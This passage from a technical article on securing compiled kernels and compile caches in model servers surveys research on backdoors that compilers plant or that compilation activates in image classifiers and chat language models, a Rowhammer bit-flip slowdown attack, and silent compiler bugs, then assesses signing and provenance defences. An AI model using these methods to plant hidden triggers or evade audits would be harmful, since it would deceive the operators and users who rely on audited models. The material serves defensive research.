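PyTorch's developers use a similar shared cache to speed up test builds of PyTorch. PyTorch's *SECURITY.md* describes those builds as susceptible to cache corruption, and therefore warns against publishing the resulting binaries or running them anywhere with access to sensitive information. A model server that handles private requests has such access, and it routinely runs binaries from a compile cache.

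An operator who suspects a poisoned cache can delete it and let the server compile again from the signed source, but there are several caches to clear. The vLLM debugging guide gives commands for clearing vLLM's folder and for clearing PyTorch's folder in `/tmp`. The NVIDIA driver keeps a separate cache of compiled PTX. In *Profiling torch.compile*, a thread on PyTorch's developer forum, a user measuring cold starts turned off one cache with a PyTorch setting and the driver's with `CUDA_CACHE_DISABLE=1`, then asked whether there were any more. If the machines share a remote store, the operator should disconnect or clear it first, or the server will copy the same entry back to the local disk.

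## What harm has been shown in compiled model code that weight audits miss?

Researchers have shown that a model whose weights pass inspection can, after compilation, contain a backdoor, run a hundred times too slowly or return wrong answers. In a weight audit, the auditor records the digest of the trained model file, runs the model on test inputs and may scan it for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours triggered by a particular pattern in the input (the trigger). *Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations?* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual workflow, in which the auditor runs the downloaded model in eager mode (without compilation) and the operator turns on the compiler only for deployment. The code that answers users' requests therefore differs from the code the auditor tested.

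### A compiler that plants a backdoor

The earliest of these experiments, *ImpNet* (Clifford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022), altered TVM, an open-source compiler for machine-learning models, so that it added a backdoor during compilation. The altered compiler inserts a small trigger detector into the model's graph without changing the weights. If the detector finds the trigger in an input, the compiled model returns an output that the attacker chose. Otherwise it returns its normal output.

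For text, the trigger is the spacing between repeated uses of a common word such as "and". In one demonstration, a model that screens text for harmful content flagged a threat to blow up buses, but passed a similar threat with "and" in the right places. The trigger used seven gaps of up to nine tokens each, which allows 9⁷ patterns, or about 4.8 million (22 bits). The chosen pattern didn't occur anywhere in Wikipedia, so an auditor is very unlikely to hit it by chance. For images, the trigger is a faint pattern in a patch of 10 × 10 pixels with three colour channels, which gives 300 bits.

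The backdoor worked every time the trigger was present, and accuracy on ordinary inputs didn't fall. When Clifford and colleagues decompiled one infected language model, they found that the backdoor had added about 600 lines to a 12,000-line function, in a program of tens of thousands of lines. They concluded that finding such a backdoor in the binary is generally intractable unless the defender already knows how the attack works.

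The attacker has to control the compiler, or at least the part of it that targets one kind of hardware. They could distribute a doctored copy of the compiler, or contribute a malicious optimization pass to an open-source project and hope that the maintainers miss it. They could also bypass the victim's compiler by distributing a model that is already compiled.

The experiment used ahead-of-time compilation for a CPU, so it didn't directly test a JIT compiler on a GPU server. But the attack only needs a point where the compiler can rewrite the model's graph, and torch.compile has several, including the custom passes that vLLM accepts.

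Whether provenance for run-time code would have caught the backdoor depends on how the backdoor got in. If the server's record of each compilation included the digests of the compiler and every extra pass, a verifier with a list of approved digests would detect an altered compiler or an unknown pass. But if the maintainers had accepted the malicious pass into an official release, the record would be accurate and the verifier would approve it. Clifford and colleagues make a similar point about signatures. A signature shows that a model came from someone with access to the key, but the user must still trust that person's whole supply chain. They call for provenance along the whole pipeline, including the compiler, and urge compiler teams to watch their source code closely.

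Later research has found related tampering in conversion tools. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, cites security disclosures about models on public hubs to which hidden backdoor branches were added during export to ONNX or TensorFlow's format. An audit of the weights alone would miss such a branch, but the branch is in the exported file, so a digest of that file covers it. A build attestation could also record which tool exported the file.

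### An honest compiler that activates a backdoor

An attacker may be able to backdoor a model without modifying the compiler. Compiled code often adds numbers in a different order from uncompiled code, so its results differ slightly. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues built models that behave normally until an official, unmodified compiler processes them.

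The first test compared ordinary models before and after compilation, using three image classifiers and 100 random test images. No compiled model gave exactly the same scores as the original, but the differences were below about one millionth and never changed the label the model chose.

The attack uses thresholds to amplify such a tiny difference. Many layers of a neural network output zero for values below a threshold and pass larger values on. Suppose an internal value is 0.4999999 in eager mode and 0.5000001 after compilation. With a threshold of 0.5, the value gets through only in the compiled model. The attacker chooses thresholds so that this happens only for inputs with the trigger, and trains the later layers to respond when it does.

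Chen and colleagues tested six image classifiers with torch.compile, TVM and ONNX Runtime, each on a CPU and a GPU. Before compilation, the trigger produced the attacker's label about as often as chance, and four backdoor detectors gave the models scores similar to those of clean models. After compilation, the trigger worked on 96.6% to 100% of inputs. On inputs without the trigger, the compiled and uncompiled models agreed at least 99.9% of the time, so a routine comparison would show almost no difference. In smaller tests, the attack's success rate was 100% with TensorRT and 99% on BERT and RoBERTa, two language models used to classify text.

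Wang, Yang and colleagues extended the idea to seven chat-style language models with between 1 and 8 billion parameters. The attacker publishes altered weights but does not control the victim's software. The backdoor activates only when the prompt contains a trigger and the model runs with optimized execution. The researchers tested it on four tasks with two possible answers each, such as judging whether a medical treatment is safe or deciding whether an AI agent should make a certain function call.

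The tests covered three kinds of optimization: torch.compile's Inductor, CUDA Graphs, and INT8, which stores numbers in 8 bits. The average success rate for each kind was between 61.7% and 95.4%, and some individual combinations reached 100%. CUDA Graphs only replay kernels, so any numerical difference presumably comes from how PyTorch prepares the graph for recording. Backdoors made for Inductor often worked in vLLM too, although the success rate varied a lot. The attack is less reliable than the one on image classifiers, but an attacker who publishes a popular model may not need it to work on every server.

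Provenance checks would not have detected either attack. The compiler is the official one, the kernels do what their source specifies within rounding error, and a signed record of the compilation would be accurate. The weights contain the malicious part, and their digest is also correct.

The record could still help the auditor identify which compiled version to test. Chen and colleagues made one backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time with torch.compile on a GPU and no better than chance in the five other combinations of compiler and hardware. Testing that model on a CPU, or with another compiler, would not have revealed the backdoor. The auditor also has to search for triggers in the compiled model, because inputs without the trigger give normal results. Wang, Yang and colleagues report that many compilers remove the gradient calculations that such a search may need, but torch.compile keeps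 them.

Other defences work on the weights. When Chen and colleagues trained three of their backdoored models further, the attack's success rate fell from about 100% to 24%, 18% and 5%, still above chance. Wang, Yang and colleagues cut attack success to 2% or less with the strongest of their three defences.

Chen and colleagues also looked for triggers that nobody had planted. They compiled 100 of the most downloaded models on Hugging Face with torch.compile. For each model, they adjusted ordinary photographs until the two highest scores were almost equal, then checked whether compilation changed the label. For 31 models they found a pattern that changed the label at least 80% of the time, even when they filled the rest of the image with random values.

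This finding is weaker evidence of danger than the planted backdoors. The patterns cover a large part of the image, and someone who can control that much of it can probably fool the uncompiled model too. Compilation only changes which of two nearly tied labels the model picks, as a rounding error can change whether a language model picks "know" or "have".

### One flipped bit in the host's memory

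An attacker can also alter code after the server has loaded it. JITterFlip, an attack that Wang, Zhang and colleagues published in 2026, relies on Rowhammer, a hardware fault in memory chips. When a program repeatedly reads certain rows of memory, electrical charge leaks from neighbouring rows, and bits there can flip between 0 and 1. The program doesn't need permission to read or write those neighbouring rows.

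The target is the CPU code that decides which compiled version of a model to run and then sends the work to the GPU. This code makes decisions using conditional jumps, and the machine-code encodings of two opposite jumps can differ by a single bit. If that bit flips, the program takes the wrong path whenever it reaches the jump. For example, the server may reject valid compiled code and fall back to a much slower method.

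In the end-to-end tests, the researchers flipped one bit with Rowhammer while a model was running and timed a request for 32 tokens:

| Model | Normal time | Time after the flip | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.847 s | 105.890 s | 125× |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.785 s | 76.466 s | 97× |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.732 s | 77.916 s | 106× |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.046 s | 107.270 s | 103× |

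In all four cases, the output was identical to normal, so checking the answers would not have revealed the fault. Most users would have given up long before the answer arrived, which makes this a denial-of-service attack. Flipping bits in other jump instructions made the same models produce gibberish. Existing defences against bit flips didn't help, because they protect the weights. With two such defences on a smaller Qwen model, one flipped bit still made requests 184 and 206 times slower.

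The attack requires a program running on the same physical machine as the model server, memory that is vulnerable to Rowhammer, and knowledge of the PyTorch version in use. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model. Wang, Zhang and colleagues carried out the full attack on only one machine, with a desktop processor and 16 GiB of DDR4 memory without error correction. They used a server with error-correcting memory only to study the effects of faults. Other researchers have got past error correction with Rowhammer, so servers may not be safe, but nobody has shown this attack on one.

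The tests also ran on PyTorch's own compiler stack. vLLM drops Dynamo's guards after start-up, so some of the vulnerable jumps might have a different effect in vLLM, or none.

Despite the name, the altered code was probably not generated at run time, at least in the slowdown attack. The researchers found the vulnerable jumps by analysing the published source of PyTorch 2.9.1, and they describe the target as a page of executable code loaded from a file. In one slowdown test, the jump was in PyTorch's own code for looking up compiled versions of a model. An ordinary PyTorch installation includes that code, so an image's attestation would cover it.

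The evidence is less clear for the attacks that produce gibberish, because Wang, Zhang and colleagues don't give the origin of each jump. They refer at one point to "JIT-generated serving-control code", and their analysis includes the launchers that start GPU kernels. According to Red Hat, Triton generates driver stubs and other binaries at run time and saves them in its cache directory, so code loaded from a file may have been generated at run time rather than shipped.

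Provenance wouldn't have caught the attack in either case, because the bit flips only in memory, after any check at loading time, and the file on disk still has the right digest. Signed libraries and generated code are equally exposed. The researchers suggest monitoring how long requests take and watching for unexpected recompilation or fallback, as vLLM's JIT monitor partly does. They also suggest duplicating important jumps so that one flipped bit can't change the decision.

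Wang, Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study whose attacks came closer to generated code. It used Rowhammer to flip bits in executables that the compilers TVM and Glow had produced from models. Those executables did the models' arithmetic on the CPU, and the flipped bits corrupted the output. A digest of each executable wouldn't have helped either, for the same reason.

### Compiler bugs that nobody planted

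Compilers also produce wrong code by accident. *Demystifying the Silence of Correctness Bugs in PyTorch Compiler* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies bugs in torch.compile that give wrong results without a crash or warning. Of the 296 bug reports that PyTorch's developers marked as high priority in the year to April 2025, 57 (19%) were about silent wrong results from torch.compile, almost as many as were about its crashes.

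The researchers then examined two years of closed reports and found 116 silent bugs that developers had confirmed and explained:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Typical problem |
|---|---|---|
| Translating operations | 44 | Wrong results for extreme values or unusual settings |
| Handling memory | 39 | A change to one tensor fails to reach another that shares its memory |
| Capturing or reusing the graph | 23 | A step is missing, or the program reuses an outdated graph |
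| Elsewhere | 10 | Unsuitable compiler flags, number formats or outside libraries |

In one example, a model stores the numbers 2, 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 and should return the next one on each call. The compiled version returned 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 and 5, so a test that called the model only once would have passed. The model keeps its place with a counter, but the guards didn't track the counter properly, so torch.compile reused an outdated graph.

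Automatic testing tools miss most of these bugs. Li and colleagues ran five tools on 77 of the known bugs, and the tools together found 26. They found none of the 15 bugs in graph capture or reuse, partly because they usually run a compiled model only once. A new tool that used a language model to modify existing tests found 23 more bugs. PyTorch's developers confirmed all 23 and marked 14 as high priority.

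Google has had similar trouble with the XLA compiler on its own AI chips, called TPUs. *XLA from the Trenches* (Cano, Saadat and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new testing system had led to fixes for more than 142 compiler bugs, with another 103 findings under review. The system mainly targeted silent errors, though some of the bugs cause crashes. XLA already had nearly 200,000 test cases, which take more than a million executions to run on every supported platform. Bugs still escaped because the compiler can combine operations, tensor shapes and tile sizes in far more ways than anyone can test.

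As part of its solution, Google added a correctness check to autotuning. While the autotuner times each candidate on a TPU, the system compares the candidate's output with that of the default configuration. Simple autotuners measure only speed, so they could select a faulty candidate that skips some of the work. Google also uses groups of AI agents to read the compiler's source, write tests aimed at weak points and draft fixes, which human maintainers must approve.

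Hand-written kernels have bugs too. *Racer* (2026), which describes a tool for checking GPU kernels, reports 82 distinct bugs in 23 libraries, 76 of them previously unknown. By the time of publication, developers or independent checks had confirmed 41 of the new ones. Of all 82 bugs, 41 showed up as wrong outputs and 35 as memory errors or interference between threads. Many of these libraries ship their kernels as source code, so a signed image can contain a bug before anything is compiled.

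Provenance doesn't prevent ordinary bugs. A correct record would show that the approved compiler made the kernel from the approved source, but the kernel would still be wrong. The record would be more useful after somebody found the bug, because an operator who knew which kernels each server had run, and when, could more easily work out which past answers might be wrong.

### Incidents outside the laboratory

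At least one compiler bug has affected a major AI service. In August and early September 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's language model, complained that its answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three separate infrastructure bugs, and says that the first complaints were hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback.

One of the three bugs was in XLA's compiler for TPUs. The other two, a routing error and a server misconfiguration, had nothing to do with compilation. According to InfoQ (2025), the compiler bug had been latent and affected requests to Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks. The miscompiled operation was an approximate top-k, which quickly finds the highest-scoring candidates for the next token. An audit of the weights would not have found the bug, because the fault was in the code that used the model's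 scores.

Li and colleagues also cite a silent bug in torch.compile that kept OLMo, an open language model, from converging during training. The damage ended up in the weights, where an auditor could measure the poor performance but not its cause.

ImpNet, JITterFlip and the backdoors that compilation activates are deliberate attacks, but all are laboratory demonstrations, and none of the studies that describe them reports their use against a working model server. The nearest real attack is the poisoning of TanStack's package cache, which involved no GPU code. Attackers do target this software. Clifford and colleagues mention a real attack in which somebody added a malicious dependency to PyTorch, but they don't report any tampering with compiled models.

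Red Hat engineers, who propose signatures for Triton's cache, concede that "the potential for outright exploitation is unclear". They are more confident about the risk of denial of service, corruption and other failures at run time.

An intruder who can write to a server's cache can often steal data or credentials with ordinary CPU code, which is easier than writing a malicious GPU kernel. A hidden kernel makes more sense for an attacker who wants to change a model's answers for a long time without anyone noticing.

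The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. Anthropic's engineers needed weeks to trace a drop in quality that nobody was trying to hide. An investigator with no reference digest for a tampered kernel might well blame its wrong answers on a compiler bug.

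## Can the kernels be compiled in advance, signed and shipped?

An operator can compile most of a server's kernels in advance, sign them and ship them to every machine with the same kind of GPU. An auditor can then compare a suspect kernel with a reference digest. Engineers at Red Hat have built tools for each step, and the tools also shorten start-up, which gives operators a reason besides security to use them. But a signature on a set of kernels doesn't show how they were compiled, and a server will eventually need a kernel that isn't in the set.

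### A compile cache as a container image

Red Hat's *Skip the JITters* (2026) introduced Model Cache Vault (MCV), a tool that packs a compile cache from Triton or vLLM into a container image. Maryam Tahhan and Alessandro Sangiorgi (2025), in *From Cold Start to Warp Speed*, had announced a working prototype for Triton the previous September. The procedure has five steps:

1. Run the model on a machine with the right GPU, so that the compilers fill the cache directory.
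2. Pack the directory into an image with MCV.
3. Sign the image's digest with Cosign, Sigstore's signing tool.
4. Upload the image to a registry, the kind of server that stores container images.
5. On each target machine, verify the signature, download the image and extract the files into the server's cache directory.

Red Hat's example image contains a single Triton kernel that adds two vectors, and the cache is about 80 KB. MCV labels the image with the number of cache entries, the GPU platform and the architecture, in this case AMD's `gfx90a`. Before extracting the cache, MCV detects the machine's GPU and compares it with the label. Like TensorRT's compatibility check, this catches mistakes, but whoever builds the image can give it any label, so protection against an attacker has to come from the signature.

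To sign, an engineer logs in with a GitHub, Google or Microsoft account. Cosign creates a temporary key, obtains a certificate for it, and records the signing in a public log that nobody can delete entries from. Red Hat recommends signing a digest rather than a tag such as `latest`.

In a demonstration, Red Hat ran the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on one machine with two AMD GPUs. Start-up took 112 seconds with no cache. In the second run, an init container (a helper that Kubernetes runs before the main container) extracted a ready-made vLLM cache, and start-up took just over 62 seconds. Lee reports in *Reduce vLLM Pod Cold Starts with KServe Kernel Caching* that a similar method cut the time before a vLLM server was ready by 30–70%, depending on the model and GPU.

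### Checking signatures when Triton looks up a kernel

After MCV extracts the files, they sit in an ordinary directory, where the server finds them by cache key as before. An intruder who can write to that directory can still replace a kernel. Triton Cache Extensions (TCE), which Red Hat described a week after MCV, move the signature check to when Triton looks up a kernel.

TCE supplies a class for Triton's `TRITON_CACHE_MANAGER` setting. The class searches a list of caches in order, and each cache can have its own public key. To fill a signed cache, the operator runs the program with an empty cache, tests the resulting kernels, and then runs a script that copies them to a second directory and signs every file. The private key can stay on the signing machine.

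If a file doesn't match its signature, TCE raises an error, which usually ends the run. Red Hat tested this by replacing the contents of one file with 4,096 random bytes, and the program stopped with "Invalid signature". The damaged file was the kernel's assembly code, which people can read but the GPU doesn't execute, so TCE also protects the files that an auditor would read.

Red Hat states two limits of the design, and its example configuration adds a third.

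TCE can't sign a kernel as Triton compiles it. Each cache entry includes an index file with the full paths of the entry's other files. Moving the entry to the signed directory means rewriting the index, which would invalidate an earlier signature. A kernel that Triton compiles during a request therefore stays unsigned until somebody copies it to that directory. Signing it immediately would also require keeping the private key on the server, where an intruder could use it.

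PyTorch and vLLM can also bypass the check. They take compiled kernels from Triton, keep them in their own caches and load them with their own code. According to Red Hat, TCE can act only once, when Triton is first invoked, and later loads come from the PyTorch or vLLM cache. This seriously limits TCE on a model server, where torch.compile generates many of the kernels. MCV is more useful to an operator who runs vLLM, because it packages vLLM's own cache.

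The third limit comes from choosing to allow a fallback. Red Hat's example sets `"fallback": true`, so if the signed cache has no entry for a kernel, Triton compiles one and stores it, unsigned, in its usual cache directory. Triton normally checks that directory before compiling, so an intruder can delete a signed entry and put an altered kernel in the usual directory under the same key. Triton will then presumably load the altered kernel without checking a signature.

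The way Triton loads code leaves two smaller gaps. TCE checks the files and returns their names, and a small CPU program that Triton generates then opens them and passes the kernel to the GPU. First, an intruder could swap a file between the check and the loading. A read-only directory would prevent this, and Red Hat suggests using TCE alongside read-only images. Second, the CPU program is itself generated at run time, and Red Hat's example leaves it unsigned even though it loads the signed GPU code.

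### Delivering caches to a cluster

GPU Kernel Manager (GKM), another Red Hat project, delivers MCV's images to the machines in a Kubernetes cluster. *GKM Security Model* describes how it verifies them:

1. A user submits a request that names a cache image, for example by tag.
2. GKM's admission webhook, a type of admission controller, finds the digest behind the tag and verifies the Cosign signature. It rejects an image without a valid signature, and otherwise writes the digest into a protected field of the request.
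3. An agent on each machine downloads the image by that digest, extracts the cache and checks that it suits the GPU and driver.

The model server's container then mounts the extracted cache as a directory.

The agents don't verify the signature again, so anyone who can edit the protected field can choose the kernels for the whole cluster. According to the security model, Kubernetes's ordinary permissions can't protect this one field, so the webhook must check who is making each change. If the webhook is missing or misconfigured, a user can insert a digest that nobody has verified. The signature check also happens before extraction, so it can't detect later changes to the extracted files. To guard against those changes, the operator needs a read-only mount, or TCE where it works.

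Kyverno, a policy engine for Kubernetes, performs a similar check on ordinary container images. In an example from its documentation, Kyverno replaces a signed image's tag with its digest and lets it run, but blocks an unsigned image with the message "signature not found". The GKM security model deferred the use of Kyverno because it couldn't yet insert digests into GKM's type of request. The later README for Red Hat's *GPU-kernel-manager-operator* lists Kyverno as the component that verifies signatures.

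GKM was still at an early stage in mid-2026. Its repository, which now also contains MCV, had no published release in May. According to the README, making a cache image is a manual job, and signing it is optional but recommended in production. Red Hat (2026) says that operators can already use GKM on its own and that it is being integrated into KServe, an open-source system for serving models on Kubernetes. At a PyTorch conference in April, McFall and Tahhan (2026) presented a way to sign, verify and mount cache images with KServe. Red Hat introduced MCV and TCE as work in progress and didn't promise that either would become part of a supported product.

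### Compiled files from PyTorch

PyTorch's AOTInductor can also compile a graph captured with `torch.export` straight to a single archive file, mainly for programs that don't use Python. For an NVIDIA GPU, the archive includes a shared library and cubins. For Python programs, PyTorch has an experimental function, `aot_compile()`, that carries out every stage in advance, including Triton compilation and autotuning.

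A build platform could put either kind of file into the server's image, and the image's ordinary attestation would then cover the compiled code. This is the simplest form of the remedy, because there is no second artifact to deliver and verify. But the platform would need a GPU of the right model for autotuning, and the publisher would need a separate image for each GPU model or one large image with code for all of them.

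A file from `aot_compile()` is valid only for the tensor shapes, number formats and devices of the example inputs. If a developer compiles a function with 3 × 4 tensors and a user's input is 5 × 4, a guard fails and the call stops with an error, unless the developer has turned the guards off. Ordinary torch.compile would generate new code instead, so the error is better for an operator who wants no unsigned code.

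vLLM has its own compilation system, so its operators can't simply switch to these files. In April 2026, zou3519 (2026) proposed a `vllm compile` command in a draft change titled *Add compile-only mode*. The command would fill vLLM's torch.compile cache and then exit, using stand-ins for the model's weights and less than 10 MB of GPU memory. A build job could run it without having the trained weights at all. The draft leaves hand-written Triton kernels and FlashInfer's kernels for later.

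Snapshot, which NVIDIA (2026) released in November, captures those kernels too by saving the CPU and GPU memory of a server that has finished starting up. Another machine with the same GPU model and driver can restore this copy and continue from there, without loading weights or compiling. In NVIDIA's tests, restoring took 3.6 to 42.7 seconds, 8 to 36 times faster than a cold start.

A snapshot includes every kernel in the server's memory when it is taken, whichever compiler produced it, so an operator could sign them all at once. But the signature would be hard to use as evidence. A snapshot can be as large as 1 TB, with the kernels mixed in among weights and working data. Memory contents vary from run to run, so two snapshots of the same server would almost certainly have different digests, and a verifier couldn't check one by making another. Restoring a snapshot also runs whatever code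 is in it, as with a TensorRT engine.

### A signature is not provenance

A valid signature on a cache image shows that somebody with access to the signing account approved those bytes. Suppose an intruder alters a kernel in the cache directory before the operator runs MCV, so that it adds 2 where the source adds 1. MCV packs the altered kernel with the others, the operator signs the image, GKM's webhook accepts it, and the altered kernel reaches every machine in the cluster.

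Lee's KServe design captures the kernels when a model first starts in the cluster, stores them as signed artifacts and loads them into later servers. If the first server was compromised, all the later ones would load its kernels with a valid signature. The TCE workflow tests kernels before signing them. The test should catch a kernel that returns wrong answers on ordinary inputs but would probably miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

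Hugging Face ties the signatures on its precompiled kernels more closely to the build. *🤗 Kernels* (2026) explains that verification checks whether a trusted GitHub workflow in a trusted repository made the signature. The build tool also embeds the source commit in each kernel and runs in a sandbox, which is meant to let anyone rebuild the kernel and compare the two copies. Hugging Face's *kernels verify-signature* describes a command that checks the signer, the signed metadata and the digests of the kernel's files. As of July 2026, the software didn't run this check automatically when it loaded a kernel, although by default it accepted kernels only from publishers on a trusted list.

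Hugging Face also tells kernel developers never to accept a contribution that includes compiled files, even if its source code looks fine, and to rebuild the kernel on their own machines. The same rule would suit compile caches.

An operator could go further and publish full provenance for a kernel cache. Here is an invented example in SLSA's format, with plain descriptions in place of identifiers and digests:

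```json
{
  "_type": "in-toto Statement, version 1",
  "subject": [
    { "name": "kernel cache image", "digest": { "sha256": "..." } },
    { "name": "fused_add.cubin",    "digest": { "sha256": "..." } }
  ],
  "predicateType": "SLSA provenance, version 1",
  "predicate": {
    "buildDefinition": {
      "buildType": "vLLM kernel cache build",
      "externalParameters": {
        "model": "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct",
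        "gpusPerServer": 2,
        "tokensPerBatch": "1 to 8192",
        "tunedBatchSizes": [1, 8, 64],
        "customPasses": []
      },
      "internalParameters": {
        "gpu": "NVIDIA H100",
        "driver": "exact version",
        "cacheAtStart": "empty"
      },
      "resolvedDependencies": [
        { "uri": "vLLM source commit",  "digest": { "sha1": "..." } },
        { "uri": "server image",        "digest": { "sha256": "..." } },
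        { "uri": "Triton compiler",     "digest": { "sha256": "..." } },
        { "uri": "ptxas assembler",     "digest": { "sha256": "..." } },
        { "uri": "model configuration", "digest": { "sha256": "..." } }
      ]
    },
    "runDetails": {
      "builder": { "id": "GPU build platform" },
      "byproducts": [
        { "name": "tuning log", "digest": { "sha256": "..." } }
      ]
    }
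  }
}
```

The operator chooses the external parameters, and the build platform fills in the internal ones. Byproducts are files that a build generates but that aren't part of its product. In the earlier formula, K = digest(compile(image, E)), this statement supplies K, most of E and the digest of the image.

A real statement would list every cubin as a subject. An auditor who extracted a kernel from a running server could then hash it and look for the digest in the statement. A doctored compiler would change the compiler digests, and an added pass would appear as an unexpected entry under `customPasses`. A verifier could use the tuning log to repeat the build with the same kernel choices, so timing noise would no longer explain a mismatch.

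The driver's version matters because the driver may compile any PTX that has no matching cubin. Even if the statement records that version, it can't identify the code that the driver's compiler produces on another machine, so the build should supply a cubin for every kernel.

SLSA doesn't require a complete list of dependencies, so whoever defines this build type would have to make the entries above mandatory. The job also needs to start with an empty cache, because an altered kernel left over from earlier work could otherwise enter the product while the statement listed only approved inputs. The verifier still has to trust the build platform. NVIDIA's advice to build TensorRT engines on a trusted host applies equally to kernel caches.

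### How many caches an operator needs

The number of caches grows by multiplication. Take a company that serves two models and is halfway through an upgrade of vLLM:

| What varies | Values | Caches so far |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 2 | 2 |
| GPU model | A100, L40S, H100 | 6 |
| vLLM version | Old and new | 12 |
| GPUs per server | 1, 2 or 4 | 36 |

If each build took 112 seconds, like the cold start in Red Hat's demonstration, running all 36 one after another would take 67 minutes. Each new vLLM release would add 18 more builds. A scheduled job could handle these builds.

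Input shapes don't add to this total, because vLLM compiles one graph for any number of tokens, and any versions tuned for particular batch sizes can go into the same cache. With `aot_compile()`, they would multiply it. PyTorch writes each GPU's position in the group into the compiled code by default, so servers with 1, 2 and 4 GPUs need seven files between them instead of three. For eight fixed batch sizes, the company would need 2 × 3 × 2 × 7 × 8 = 672 files. A PyTorch setting, `compile_on_one_rank`, lets all the GPUs in a group share a file, which would reduce the total to 288.

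A publisher who wants to serve everyone needs far more caches. Covering 300 AI models on 10 GPU models, with the same three server sizes, would take 9,000 caches per release, or about 12 days of compiling on one machine. A large vendor could manage that, but each on-off setting that affects the generated code doubles the number, and customers can also write their own compiler passes. The publisher can't predict all of these configurations, while an operator knows which ones are in use and can build only those. So the operator is usually the better party to compile and sign the cache, starting from the publisher's signed image.

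Developers can reduce the number of builds they need. Hugging Face used to need a new build of a kernel for each PyTorch version, but it now supports an interface that lets one build work with later PyTorch versions for roughly two years. This helps with hand-written kernels that developers ship as binaries, but not with a vLLM cache, whose key changes with the server's code.

### When a kernel is missing

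Whatever set of kernels the operator ships, some server will eventually need one that wasn't included. The server can then either stop or compile the missing kernel and run code that no signature covers.

| Event | If the server refuses | If the server compiles |
|---|---|---|
| A new GPU model joins the cluster | Its servers don't start | They start slowly, with unsigned kernels |
| The operator upgrades vLLM but not the cache | The upgrade fails at once | The server ignores the signed cache and compiles everything |
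| An intruder deletes a signed entry | An outage | An unsigned kernel takes its place |
| A request needs a new hand-written kernel | The request fails | The request is slow, and the kernel is unsigned |

Red Hat chose a cache over strict ahead-of-time compilation partly so that a server with no image for its hardware could still compile the kernels and start. In that case, ahead-of-time compilation "would simply fail". This is a strong argument for a cache when a company is adding machines during a surge in demand.

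The vLLM upgrade is the best argument for refusing to compile missing kernels. The new version computes new keys, so none of the old entries match. A server that compiles whatever is missing will start, pass its health checks and answer requests. The only symptom may be that start-up takes about 50 seconds longer, so the operator could go on believing that signed kernels were running. If the server refused to compile them, the operator would discover the mistake before the new version served any users.

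Refusing is also less disruptive at startup than during a request. vLLM finishes compiling its torch.compile graphs before it accepts requests, so a refusal at that stage keeps one new server out of service while the old ones keep running. A hand-written Triton kernel may compile in the middle of a request, and a refusal then causes an error for the user. vLLM's JIT monitor can raise such an error.

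A sensible arrangement for most operators is to allow compilation in testing and refuse it in production. The test servers receive realistic traffic and log every kernel they have to compile, and the build platform adds those kernels to the signed cache before the release. Where an outage would be worse than running unsigned kernels, a production server could compile too. It should write new kernels to a directory that starts empty and is deleted on restart, so that it never loads an unsigned kernel from an earlier run. It should also log each new kernel's digest, so that the operator knows which kernels are unsigned and can have the build platform compile and sign them.

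## Can the machine that compiles the code vouch for it?

A machine can vouch for code that it compiles if the verifier can tell which compiler ran and an intruder can't use the machine's signing key. Since Android 12, Android phones have signed some of the code they compile. A model server could do something similar inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the hardware protects from the host and whose starting state the hardware can attest. The operator then wouldn't have to predict every kernel, as they would with a signed cache. But NVIDIA's GPU attestation doesn't cover the kernels that a server loads, so the server would have to record them itself.

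### Signing code on a phone

Android ships much of its own code as bytecode, which the Android Runtime (ART) compiles to machine code. Google can update ART separately from the rest of the system, and the phone may then have to recompile the system server, which runs many of Android's services, and the core libraries that apps share. The phone stores the compiled code on `/data`, a writable partition, so an intruder might alter it.

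The Android Open Source Project's *On-device signing architecture* describes two programs that deal with this. One, `odrefresh`, compiles the files, and the other, `odsign`, signs and checks them:

1. Early in the boot, just after the phone mounts `/data`, `odsign` starts `odrefresh`.
2. `odrefresh` compares the compiled files with the installed versions of ART, the libraries and the system server, and recompiles anything out of date.
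3. For each new file, `odsign` turns on fs-verity, a feature of the Linux kernel. It hashes the file block by block, then hashes those hashes, and so on up to a single root hash. It also makes the file read-only.
4. `odsign` writes the root hashes to a file called `odsign.info` and signs that file.
5. On later boots, `odsign` verifies the signature on `odsign.info` and compares each file's root hash with the one listed there.

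If a digest doesn't match, the phone deletes all the compiled files on `/data` and tries to compile them again. If that fails, it falls back to JIT compilation, whose output `odsign` doesn't sign.

At boot, `odsign` compares only the root hashes, which is quick. The Linux kernel then uses fs-verity to verify each block of a file when a program reads it. This prevents an attack that is possible with Red Hat's TCE, where an intruder could swap a file after it is checked but before it is loaded.

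The signing key needs more protection than the files, because anyone who could use it later could sign altered code. Android divides the boot into numbered levels, and `odsign` creates its key at level 30, when the phone is running only code it has verified. The phone moves past level 30 before an intruder could run a program. After that, Android's key store blocks any use of the key and prevents the creation of another for that level, and `odsign` rejects keys from any other level.

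The phone enforces this with a chain of secrets. Each level has a secret K, and the phone computes the next one with HKDF, a standard one-way function for deriving keys:

K₃₁ = HKDF(K₃₀, fixed text)

The phone erases K₃₀ when it moves to level 31. It can't compute K₃₀ from K₃₁, and without K₃₀ it can't decrypt the signing key. This protection depends on K₀, the first key in the chain. In an older version of the design, an intruder who had compromised the file system and Android's access controls could create a substitute for K₀. Newer secure hardware creates that type of key only during early boot, which prevents this attack.

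A model server could use this idea. vLLM compiles its torch.compile graphs before it accepts requests, so a server could sign its cache during start-up and then give up the key until the next start. If an intruder altered a kernel on the cache volume, the server would detect the change when it next started. Any hand-written Triton kernel compiled during a request would stay unsigned, because the server would no longer have the key. The design also assumes that only trusted code runs while the key is available, which is harder to ensure on a server that loads plugins, custom compiler passes and cache files while it starts.

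### Compiling where the operating system can't interfere

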